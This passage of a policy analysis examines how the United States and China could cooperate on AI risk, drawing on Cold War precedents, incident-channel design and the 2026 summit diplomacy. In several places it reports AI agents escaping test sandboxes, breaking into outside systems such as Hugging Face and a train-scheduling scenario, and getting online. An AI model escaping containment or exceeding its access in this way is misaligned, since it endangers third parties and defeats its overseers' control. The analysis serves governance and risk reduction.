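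Chinese warnings have since become more frequent and more specific. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes an appeal to "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur". MIRI, an American institute that has long warned about superintelligent AI, was looking for encouraging statements, but journalists report similar signs. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described Chinese policymakers as already preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic researchers had warned about. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) notes that Beijing's AI safety framework warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI.

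The strongest warning came in November 2026 from *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. The essay also says that criminals used AI to attack water and power systems in several cities around the world in 2026, and that no country can deal with such risks alone. It therefore covers two of the three threats, and this last claim is close to what the coordination game requires a government to believe.

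It's unclear how much weight the essay deserves. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, as calling it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a burst of intelligence in a looser sense, and the essay doesn't call for anyone to slow down.

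Its proposals are much milder than its warning. A version on the journal's website, 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working together to build a just and reasonable system of global AI governance"), says AI must always remain under human control. But it advises countries to start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. A government that thought human survival was at stake within a few years would be unlikely to start there, unless it thought nothing else could succeed.

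American statements are less consistent. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that doesn't speak for the government, argued in September that because of that summer's incidents, the two governments should discuss loss of control explicitly despite their lack of trust. After meeting Xi in November, President Trump said that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Keeping humans involved would help prevent an accidental war but wouldn't stop an AI system from escaping a laboratory.

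Warnings about AI are weak evidence of either side's intentions, because both sides can gain from making them. A country that is behind in a race has a reason to call the race dangerous, since it would gain if the leader slowed down, while a country that is ahead has a reason to say that powerful AI is too dangerous for others to have. Measures that go against a country's own commercial interests are better evidence. In June, the US government had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 for about two weeks, which delayed an American company's sales. China's draft export controls could lose Chinese companies foreign customers. Both governments will apparently accept small commercial losses to prevent misuse. But neither measure limited how powerful a model the country's own developers could build, which is the choice in the race game.

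### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can accept that both governments see a danger and still expect them to race, because each may see the other as its main source. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* says that policy-level cooperation has collapsed. It takes the renaming of "safety" institutions as a sign of a real change in US policy, from safety, which implies that both countries are vulnerable to a common risk, to security, which implies an advantage to maximise. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also directs agencies to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, including those where the two countries might agree on rules. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* finds the same winner-takes-all thinking among American policymakers and at most Washington think tanks.

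Chinese publications blame the United States in much the same way. A week after the Hugging Face break-in became international news, the *Qiushi* website published Zhong Yan's commentary "Who takes the blame for AI possibly getting out of control?" (钟言, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, 2026). Zhong treats loss of control as a real risk and compares OpenAI's agents to an exam candidate who runs out of the room to search the teacher's desk for the answers. But Zhong also says the American approach leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety, and offers the break-in as proof. Qing Yuan's essay accuses "certain countries" of destroying trust with export controls and exclusive clubs.

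Suppose each country in the race game thinks that losing would leave it at the mercy of its rival, so that *B* is −60 instead of 20. (Abraham and colleagues assume that *B* is positive, so this goes beyond their game.) The gain from racing then doubles from 16 to 32. If a disaster costs each country 25, this turns what was a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries still believe that racing could cause a disaster, but they race because they are even more afraid of losing.

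Fear of AI therefore makes cooperation more likely, while fear of the rival makes it less likely. A frightening incident could increase either fear. If an AI escaped and killed people in both the United States and China, each government might be persuaded that the technology is the problem. If it escaped from a Chinese laboratory and killed only Americans, many Americans would conclude that China must not be allowed to win the AI race.

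The sceptics have a strong case about trust, and probably about long pauses, which require a lot of it. Their case is weaker against cooperation that doesn't affect who wins the AI race. Each government can blame the other for the race and still want to keep a virus-design model away from terrorists. Opinions can also change quickly, as they did about the ozone layer after scientists reported how much of it had gone.

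Some American policy advice would make even modest cooperation harder. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) predicts constant tension between rivalry and the need for coordination, and tells policymakers to manage it rather than choose one over the other. It recommends that the United States set up diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, but also that it keep American technology out of China's AI development, study how it might stop China from building AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to doubt an American promise to pause, but could still use an American warning about a flaw in power-station software, because Chinese engineers could check the software themselves.

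## Choosing what rivals can safely do together

Most cooperation takes more trust than sharing a warning the other side can check, because each government has to give its rival something the rival could misuse. Even when both governments want to prevent a disaster, each has to ask what the other would gain from helping.

### What cooperation can give away

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four risks of working with a rival on AI safety research. The work may make AI more powerful in general, as training on human feedback did by making models more useful as well as better behaved. It may help the rival more than it helps the country offering it. It may expose secrets unrelated to AI. For example, two countries studying how an AI system could attack a power grid might have to explain how their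 own grids work. It may also give the rival a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in software that both countries will use.

Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of work. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Verification means ways to check a claim about an AI system, for instance how much computing power went into training it. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves, and infrastructure means shared computers and research software. They rated the risks like this:

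| | Makes AI more powerful | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

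Protocols are the safest thing for rivals to work on together because they mostly record what both sides already know, though a country may push for standards that suit its own companies. Verification usually confirms a claim a developer has already made, so it seldom shows how to build a stronger model. But designing a check that works inside a chip may require both sides to discuss how the chip works, and a partner could build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such checks in public and paying people who find flaws in them.

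Evaluations are riskier because the techniques testers use to draw out the most a model can do can also improve the model. For example, simply telling models to think step by step made them much better at many tasks. Tests for dangerous knowledge also contain some of that knowledge. A rival could use shared computers for other work or tamper with them.

These ratings are judgements, and they cover only the risks. A shared definition of an incident is safe partly because it achieves little until somebody uses it. The paper also came out before the break-ins of 2026. It considers how a partner might deliberately misuse a joint test, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests harmed outsiders unintentionally. Two governments that plan to test hacking ability together should first agree who is responsible if the model gets out.

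### Six options in order of trust

How much trust a project needs depends on its form as well as its subject. Two governments that worry about AI hacking could each test their own models separately, or they could test each other's. Governments can manage the less demanding options with very little trust. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says mutual interest, not mutual trust, has kept its unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University going. The table starts with the option that needs the least trust:

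| Option | What each side gives | What could leak | How cheating would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel measures | Nothing, or an announcement | Almost nothing | It often wouldn't, but neither side depends on the other |
| Published good practice | Methods that anyone can read | Techniques that also make models stronger | Outsiders test released models and find that developers ignored it |
| Incident warnings | What went wrong, where, and how to block it | Weak points in a developer's security | A victim or a journalist reveals an incident that nobody reported |
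| Information on criminal users | Patterns of misuse, perhaps names | How companies catch criminals; methods of attack | A group that one side reported keeps working freely from the other's territory |
| Joint testing | Access to models or to the tests | Ways to draw out dangerous abilities | The model in use behaves differently from the one tested |
| Verified limits | Access to data centres or their records | Chip designs and security systems | Inspectors find chips or training runs that nobody declared |

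Cheating also does more damage further down the table. A country that ignores published advice mainly hurts itself, but one that secretly breaks a limit on training might win the AI race.

### Acting separately and publishing

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) treats this as a parallel measure. The governments negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but each had its own reasons for adopting it, whatever the other did, so neither gains much by cheating. The weakness of parallel measures is that each country does only what it was willing to do anyway.

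Publishing a safety method can change what the other side does. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans would have been among the likely victims of an unauthorised Soviet launch, so the United States stood to gain if the Soviets used the designs. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The United States shared the designs unilaterally, so it did not have to rely on a Soviet promise. It is hard to tell how much this changed Soviet weapons, but the United States would have lost little if it had changed nothing.

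Some AI safety methods resemble those locks. A rival would learn almost nothing about a model from a checklist for confirming that its sandbox is offline. Research into a model's internal workings can reveal more, so a government should check what else engineers could use that research for before publishing it.

Published tools can help a rival even when nobody planned it. Hugging Face's security team analysed the July break-in using open models, one of which came from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

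### Warnings and regular meetings

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships sometimes bumped each other, and their planes flew dangerously close. The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its main terms required each navy to avoid collisions, stay out of the other's formations, avoid manoeuvres in busy sea lanes and keep its surveillance ships at a safe distance. Smith notes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the agreement took only two nine-day sessions to negotiate, because naval staffs discussed practical matters away from political attention.

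The navies also agreed to meet every year to discuss complaints. In 1980, a few months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States counted six violations in eight days around one of its ships, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting. A legal adviser objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress, and that the Soviets might claim a delay had breached the agreement. The Americans went to Moscow, raised the violations and skipped the lavish social events.

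In 1983, Navy Secretary John Lehman said that the agreement had "worked very well". A pattern of harassment stopped when Americans complained about it at the annual meeting, and the United States changed how its own planes approached Soviet bombers. Lehman was building up the fleet to fight the Soviet Union and had little reason to flatter the Soviets. But the agreement didn't end dangerous encounters. Stars and Stripes (2016) reported in July that Russian forces had come close to American warships in the Mediterranean twice in the past month. At the annual meeting in June, the US Navy had told the Russians that such behaviour was unhelpful. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, calls these episodes rare lapses.

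The United States and China set up regular talks on maritime safety in January 1998. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, cites these talks as evidence that the two governments can keep a dialogue going if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find it useful. But such contacts have often failed in a crisis. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in 2001, calls on the hotline between Beijing and Washington went unanswered, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, the US defence secretary tried a special defence line, but the Chinese military didn't connect the call, according to *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by Kimmel. China also cancelled the maritime talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi,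 the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed in 2024.

The difference probably comes partly from what each side wanted. Both Cold War navies followed each other around the world and feared a collision. China objects to American surveillance near its coast, so it is less interested in making that surveillance safer. A government that sees its rival's AI programme as the whole problem may be equally reluctant to help make that programme's accidents less dangerous.

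It is also easier to make agreements about ships than about AI, because a captain knows at once when another ship has come too close. The annual meetings worked because both navies brought their own evidence. An AI agreement would need another source of evidence, because a developer may be able to hide an incident.

### Criminal users and joint tests

The main precedent for rivals working together against third parties is nuclear non-proliferation. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, while the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and not to help other states get nuclear weapons. In Brookings' collection of essays, Zheng Lefeng argues that the system also came to keep nuclear material from terrorists, through tight controls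 on it, duties on governments and a shared view that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable.

The treaty had clear failures. India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal and then tested one. But no terrorist group is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon. Zheng doubts that the same controls would work for AI, which is cheap, commercial and easy to copy.

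One episode from that period shows how rivals can share information without much trust. In August 1977, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. The United States didn't have to take the Soviet Union's word, because it could confirm the report with its own satellites. Both superpowers and several other governments put pressure on South Africa, which dropped the test but later built nuclear weapons.

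Information about criminals who use AI could work the same way. Kyle Chan, another contributor to the Brookings collection, suggests that the two countries tell each other what kinds of misuse they have seen, and share examples of prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour and possible suspects. If a Chinese developer reported a pattern of requests that criminals use to prepare attacks on hospitals, American developers could search their own records for it and judge whether the tip is any good.

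Sharing names and full prompts is riskier than sharing patterns of behaviour. A prompt that got past one company's safeguards may work on another's, and a list of suspects lets criminals' friends in government see whom the police are watching. A government might also ask for help against "malicious users" who turn out to be its political critics. The two sides could start with patterns of behaviour, and share names only when the suspected act is a crime in both countries.

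Joint testing is more demanding. British and American government institutes have tested models together, but their countries are allies. Rivals could agree on a test, run it separately on their own models and compare the results. Bucknall and colleagues note that testing models in many languages requires people who know those languages and cultures. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Chinese, so rivals could benefit from sharing harmless test questions. But a developer could test a better-behaved model than the one it uses, and a dishonest result might be hard to spot without access to the model.

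### Promises to hold back

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage, or knowingly help anyone else to do so. Ordinary spying on governments could continue. The deal also covered investigations, norms and dialogue, according to testimony about it (U.S. House of Representatives, *Statement for the Record*, 2015). The agreement had no inspectors, but private security companies could see some of the hacking on their customers' networks.

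The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* gives figures from a review by the security company FireEye of 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. Economic espionage operations fell from more than 60 in 2013 to just over 30 by early 2015, about two dozen around the time of the pledge, and later a handful. Most of the fall therefore came before the pledge.

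FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the decline from mid-2014 and suggests several causes. Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for themselves. Researchers had publicly exposed Chinese operations, and the United States had charged five Chinese officers in May 2014. Shortly before Xi's visit, the press reported that Washington was preparing sanctions. Even after the pledge, FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan.

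Attacks may also have fallen because hackers hid them better or moved to other targets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* reports that a senior US Justice Department official agreed that attacks had become less frequent but more focused. It adds that the security company Kaspersky found Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation companies had nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* reports that many observers expected the restraint to be temporary, and Kimmel, a former American diplomat, calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable. One difficulty was that whether an attack broke the pledge depended on the hackers' intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge.

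The pledge probably had some effect, since it gave both leaders a public reason to limit hacking. Lawfare argues that evidence from private companies that attacks had generally declined may also have kept a few ambiguous attacks from dominating the American debate. But the evidence is consistent with the country holding back partly for its own reasons and partly to avoid sanctions. An analyst who only compares attacks before and after an AI pledge could easily give the pledge too much credit.

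Limits on AI development would need much better evidence of compliance. According to Kimmel, China is reluctant to accept the openness this would require and may see a pause as a hidden way to stop it from catching up.

Research on verification can begin long before anyone agrees to a limit. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured each other's underground nuclear explosions to compare their methods. The treaty capping the size of such tests was signed in 1974 but came into force only in 1990, after the two countries agreed on how to check compliance. Inspections can also work while limiting what inspectors see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members could fly over one another's territory, but only with agreed sensors of limited sharpness, and the host could inspect the plane first. An AI equivalent might measure how much computing a data centre had done without revealing the model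 or the design of the chips.

### What to propose first

Chan wants the United States and China to adopt common safety guidelines for releasing models, share information on criminal users and set up emergency lines. Common guidelines would make it harder to exploit differences between the two countries' safety standards, and emergency lines would help if a group attacked one country and made the attack look like the other's. Qi Haotian, who responds to Chan in the same collection, supports all this if cooperation deals with specific dangers rather than ideology, proceeds in small separate steps, and leaves room for countries to develop AI. Qi would begin with parallel safeguards to keep AI from helping people with chemical and biological weapons, limited technical exchanges and joint exercises.

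In a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, Godek and Elmgren call for a standing dialogue to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up warning procedures and review incidents. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, would start smaller, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and a technical working group.

Others disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. Chris McGuire, a former official in the Biden administration, wants agreements that constrain China's AI development, and he would accept modest constraints on American AI. The analyst Paul Triolo favours a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals go too far. They want technical experts to meet regularly to share methods, without either side making its actions depend on the other's.

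McGuire's plan is the only one that directly addresses the race, but it depends on checks that don't yet exist, so MacCarthy and Schonander are right to postpone it. They are less convincing about the crisis mechanism, because their own plan includes sharing methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, which by Bucknall and colleagues' ratings could reveal more than a common procedure for warnings would. MacCarthy and Schonander also allow for a commitment to contact each other about urgent events, which is already close to a warning system.

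Their evidence from the official talks in Geneva in May 2024 is useful whichever plan governments choose. The United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people from unofficial dialogues to rate twelve topics, some of them from *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 40 American and Chinese AI documents. The former officials gave only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to repair open-source software, a better than even chance of a productive official dialogue. Weapons of mass destruction and non-state actors also ranked near the top when feasibility and importance were combined. The thirteen respondents were Kimmel's contacts and their referrals,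 so the sample is small and unrepresentative, and it included no Chinese officials. But either country can send fixes to the maintainers of open-source software without waiting for a dialogue, an advantage that the poll didn't measure.

### A model incident warning

The United States proposed an AI incident alert system to China in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). How much the system could achieve depends on its design.

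Suppose that an American developer's agent escapes from a test and breaks into the computers that schedule trains in a Chinese city. The two countries are in a dispute over Taiwan at the time. Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to American servers, and officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely. What they should conclude from a warning, or from its absence, depends on how they expect the United States to behave:

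| Expected American behaviour | Chance of an accident if a warning arrives | Chance of an accident if none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Reports 90% of accidents, calls 10% of attacks accidents | 90% | 10% |
| Reports 50% of accidents, calls 10% of attacks accidents | 83% | 36% |
| Reports 90% of accidents, calls 60% of attacks accidents | 60% | 20% |

In the first row, for example, a warning arrives in 45 of every 100 cases because of an accident and in 5 because of a lie, so 90% of warnings are true. A reliable channel helps when somebody uses it, but it also makes silence look guilty. Without a channel, the officials would have put the chance of an accident at 50%. If they expect warnings and none comes, they put it at only 10%, even if the real reason is that the developer hasn't told anyone yet. A bad design could therefore make an accident more dangerous. This one tries to avoid that:

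| Part | Choice | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI system has entered a computer in the other country without permission, or has escaped and may do so | The government waits for serious damage, and the rival discovers the intrusion first |
| Sender | One civilian office in each country, with technical staff always on call | Nobody answers, or the person who answers can't judge the message |
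| Deadline | The developer tells its government within two hours, and the government sends a warning within four more | Officials wait for a full explanation |
| Contents | Times, affected systems, how to recognise and block the agent, and whether it is still running | The rival can't check the warning or protect itself |
| Left out | The model's abilities, the method of escape and any admission of blame | The warning helps the rival attack, or lawyers delay it |
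| Follow-up | A reply within an hour, daily updates, a review after 30 days and a monthly exchange of minor cases | Warnings go missing, mistakes stand, or the line falls out of use |

This trigger is broader than Karson and Koh's. They define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. Their definition would exclude many intrusions that do little damage but look like attacks, perhaps including the one at Hugging Face. The broader trigger could produce too many messages, so the two offices would save minor cases, such as unwanted posts on a website, for the monthly exchange. Regular use would also show, before a crisis, whether the line works.

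Choosing the sender is difficult. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or discussing the models' risks with rivals, and that China has a similar problem. For the American side, Karson and Koh suggest the State Department, which already runs the American end of a nuclear risk line, with help from the Commerce Department's testing centre. For China, they suggest that the Foreign Ministry work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Civilian offices may be better able than military ones to keep communicating during a political quarrel, though a quarrel could disrupt either. As a backup, each country could name a contact in its national cyber emergency team.

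Existing rules are too slow for a six-hour deadline. American state laws give developers days to report, so the United States would need a separate, faster reporting duty for incidents that may reach another country. Callers on the current defence telephone line have to give 48 hours' notice. Six hours is a guess at what a developer and a government could manage. Officials could send a first warning sooner and correct it later.

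The warning's contents have to make lying difficult, because any government can claim that an attack was an accident. If the government also explains how to block the agent, it gives up much of what it would gain from an attack, and the other side can test the instructions at once. If the agent escaped through a flaw in widely used software, the developer should report the flaw to the software's maintainers instead of putting it in the warning. Both countries would then get the repair without either government getting a new method of attack early.

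Either government may still hide an incident. At the review, its rival could present intrusions that victims or security companies had found and ask why no warning came, much as the two navies did with dangerous manoeuvres. Timely warning through the channel also isn't guaranteed when somebody in a third country runs an agent from a downloaded model, because both governments may be unaware of it. Whichever government finds the agent first could still use the same office to tell the other how to recognise and block it.

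## Judging an agreement: the United States and China in 2026

On 26 September 2026, the United States and China announced that they would set up an incident channel, an agreed line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. A government can announce a channel without ever connecting it. Five tests help to tell a working agreement from a press release:

| Test | What can go wrong without it |
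|---|---|
| Both sides have published the same text | Each government later remembers a different promise |
| The text defines a trigger | Officials argue about whether to call while the incident spreads |
| Each side has named an office to run it | Nobody answers, or the channel closes when one official leaves |
| Somebody has used it | The first real message goes astray in a crisis |
| Conduct has changed in a way that wouldn't have happened anyway | The agreement gets credit for something else |

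Two governments that want an agreement can meet the first three tests within weeks, but the last two take longer and matter more. Beijing and Washington already had a hotline in 2001, but calls on it went unanswered after the collision near Hainan. The Soviet tip about South Africa's nuclear test site, by contrast, was useful without a special agreement.

The fifth test is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose that cross-border AI incidents between two countries fall from 20 a year to 12 after an agreement. If they were already falling by three a year, and developers' own new safeguards prevented another three, the agreement accounts for at most two of the eight-incident drop.

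Outsiders also see only what governments choose to publish. The two sides may have exchanged names and telephone numbers privately, so a missing answer means only that there is no public evidence.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI in San Francisco in November 2023, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. The two sides seem to have wanted different things. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, as wanting a specialised channel for managing risk. China treated the talks more as a way to steady the relationship, a role climate talks had once played. If so, China could count the meeting as a success simply because it took place, while the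 Americans needed it to produce results.

Six months later, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, so the statement passes the first test. The trigger is also clear, since it covers every decision to use a nuclear weapon. But the statement names no office, and outsiders can't observe whether either country keeps to it.

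The Lima agreement probably didn't change American conduct. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy had already committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. In Lima, Washington gained China's agreement to a rule the United States was following.

The rule also leaves a lot of room for AI to influence a launch decision. Under the Lima statement, a leader could order a launch because an AI system had mistaken a satellite fault for incoming missiles, and the government could still maintain that a human had decided. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines for its use.

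Asia Society reports that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department position behind it survived the change of American administration, and attributes this mainly to who had staffed the channel. The third test should therefore require an office that will still exist after an election. Officials held no further AI talks for more than two years, which Xiao calls remarkable given the pace of the technology and the number of incidents.

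### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Mythos gave the two governments a concrete danger to discuss. CICIR, one of China's oldest foreign policy institutes, published an essay on 13 May, the day President Trump arrived in the country. The essay cited Mythos as a sign of how quickly AI was advancing and argued that only China and the United States had the means to lead other countries towards effective rules.

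Mythos probably wasn't the reason China wanted to talk, though. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China, reports that in January a scholar at a Chinese state academy called for reviving the talks. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Both spoke before Anthropic announced the model.

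The two governments described the summit's result differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that talks would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesperson on the benefits of AI for human civilisation but does not mention non-state actors. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists, calls the promise of the new channels uncertain.

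China doesn't seem to have accepted Bessent's aim, or at least not as Washington understood it. Ten weeks after the summit, Beijing let Moonshot publish the weights of Kimi K3, which made a powerful model available to non-state actors. The export controls that China proposed in October may be evidence that it did accept the aim, but its commerce ministry didn't link them to the summit.

The talks also started late. Bessent had expected them to begin within four to eight weeks. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that the two sides had not yet agreed who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss, and that China wanted technical talks rather than political ones. The officials met on 20 September, 18 weeks after the summit.

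### The September proposals

Early that month, the American side's two main ideas were to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI and to ask American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent such attacks. The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, adds that Washington wanted to complain about Chinese companies copying American models and worried about a future Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos. The agenda had therefore grown beyond keeping models away from criminals to include China's own models, on which the two countries' interests conflict.

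Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan, each accompanied by a trade negotiator, and proposed that their governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc reported afterwards that Beijing hadn't said whether it accepted. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges, held during trade consultations, as candid and constructive.

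China agreed within the week. At first the summit in Washington seemed to have produced little. On 25 September, the Institute for Security and Technology's Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its fact sheet late that night, and the Chinese government confirmed the main points the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts:

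| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Governments' accounts of a summit often barely overlap, so texts this similar are an achievement, and the agreement comes close to passing the first test. Neither text covers the monitoring of cyberattacks or the sharing of information between companies.

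The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", President Trump's term for AI in general, but China's text, published a day later, doesn't use it. Either Beijing agreed to the term and immediately ignored its promise, or the White House overstated what had been agreed. The name doesn't affect anyone's safety, but the discrepancy is a warning against relying on one side's account of what the other has promised.

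No text defines what counts as an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the American fact sheet doesn't. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. OpenAI's second training pause began on the day of the Manhattan talks, after one of its models had got online. An American official who wanted to follow the agreement couldn't tell from it whether to warn China about a case like that.

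Some people on the Chinese side saw the same problem. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, spoke to people involved in the negotiations. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?") explains that the two sides had little time in September and planned to move on to specifics in November. They would need to agree on which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government failed to report. The article insists that the channel can't remain a verbal promise. These demands come close to the second and third tests, and also include a penalty, which the tests don't require. But the article isn't an official statement, and China's negotiators may want less.

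Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggests in the same article that the state could build trust with China before the federal government does, because Washington moves slowly. California would first have to let its officials share developers' incident reports with foreign governments.

### Did the dialogue meet in November?

On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The ministry had led the Chinese side in Geneva, so the answer suggests that it either no longer runs the talks or didn't want to discuss them.

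Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. The dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks were still due. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

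Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving "its models". That wording is ambiguous for open-weight models. When Kimi K3 left its sandbox, an American company was running a Chinese model. It isn't obvious whether Beijing or Washington would have had to report the incident, and each could reasonably have left it to the other.

As of 5 December, there is no known report of a November session or its results. On 24 November, the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next round as set for that month, in a caption to an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, who wanted the two governments' next topic to be what developers must do before releasing a system.

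The lack of news is fairly strong evidence that the session did not happen on time. Suppose an analyst had given it a 70% chance of happening on time, and an 80% chance that news of it would be out by now if it had. With no news, the chance that it took place on time falls to about 32% (0.14 ÷ 0.44). Both governments publicised the Geneva and Manhattan talks, so 80% may be too low. If the figure is 95%, the chance falls to about 10%.

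Either government could also claim that Trump and Xi met the deadline when they discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, since the September texts promise only an "exchange". But that discussion wouldn't have settled the definitions that the negotiators had put off. Settling them requires people who know how models fail, and much more time than one item in a summit meeting allows.

### The Shenzhen meeting

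The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without a human.

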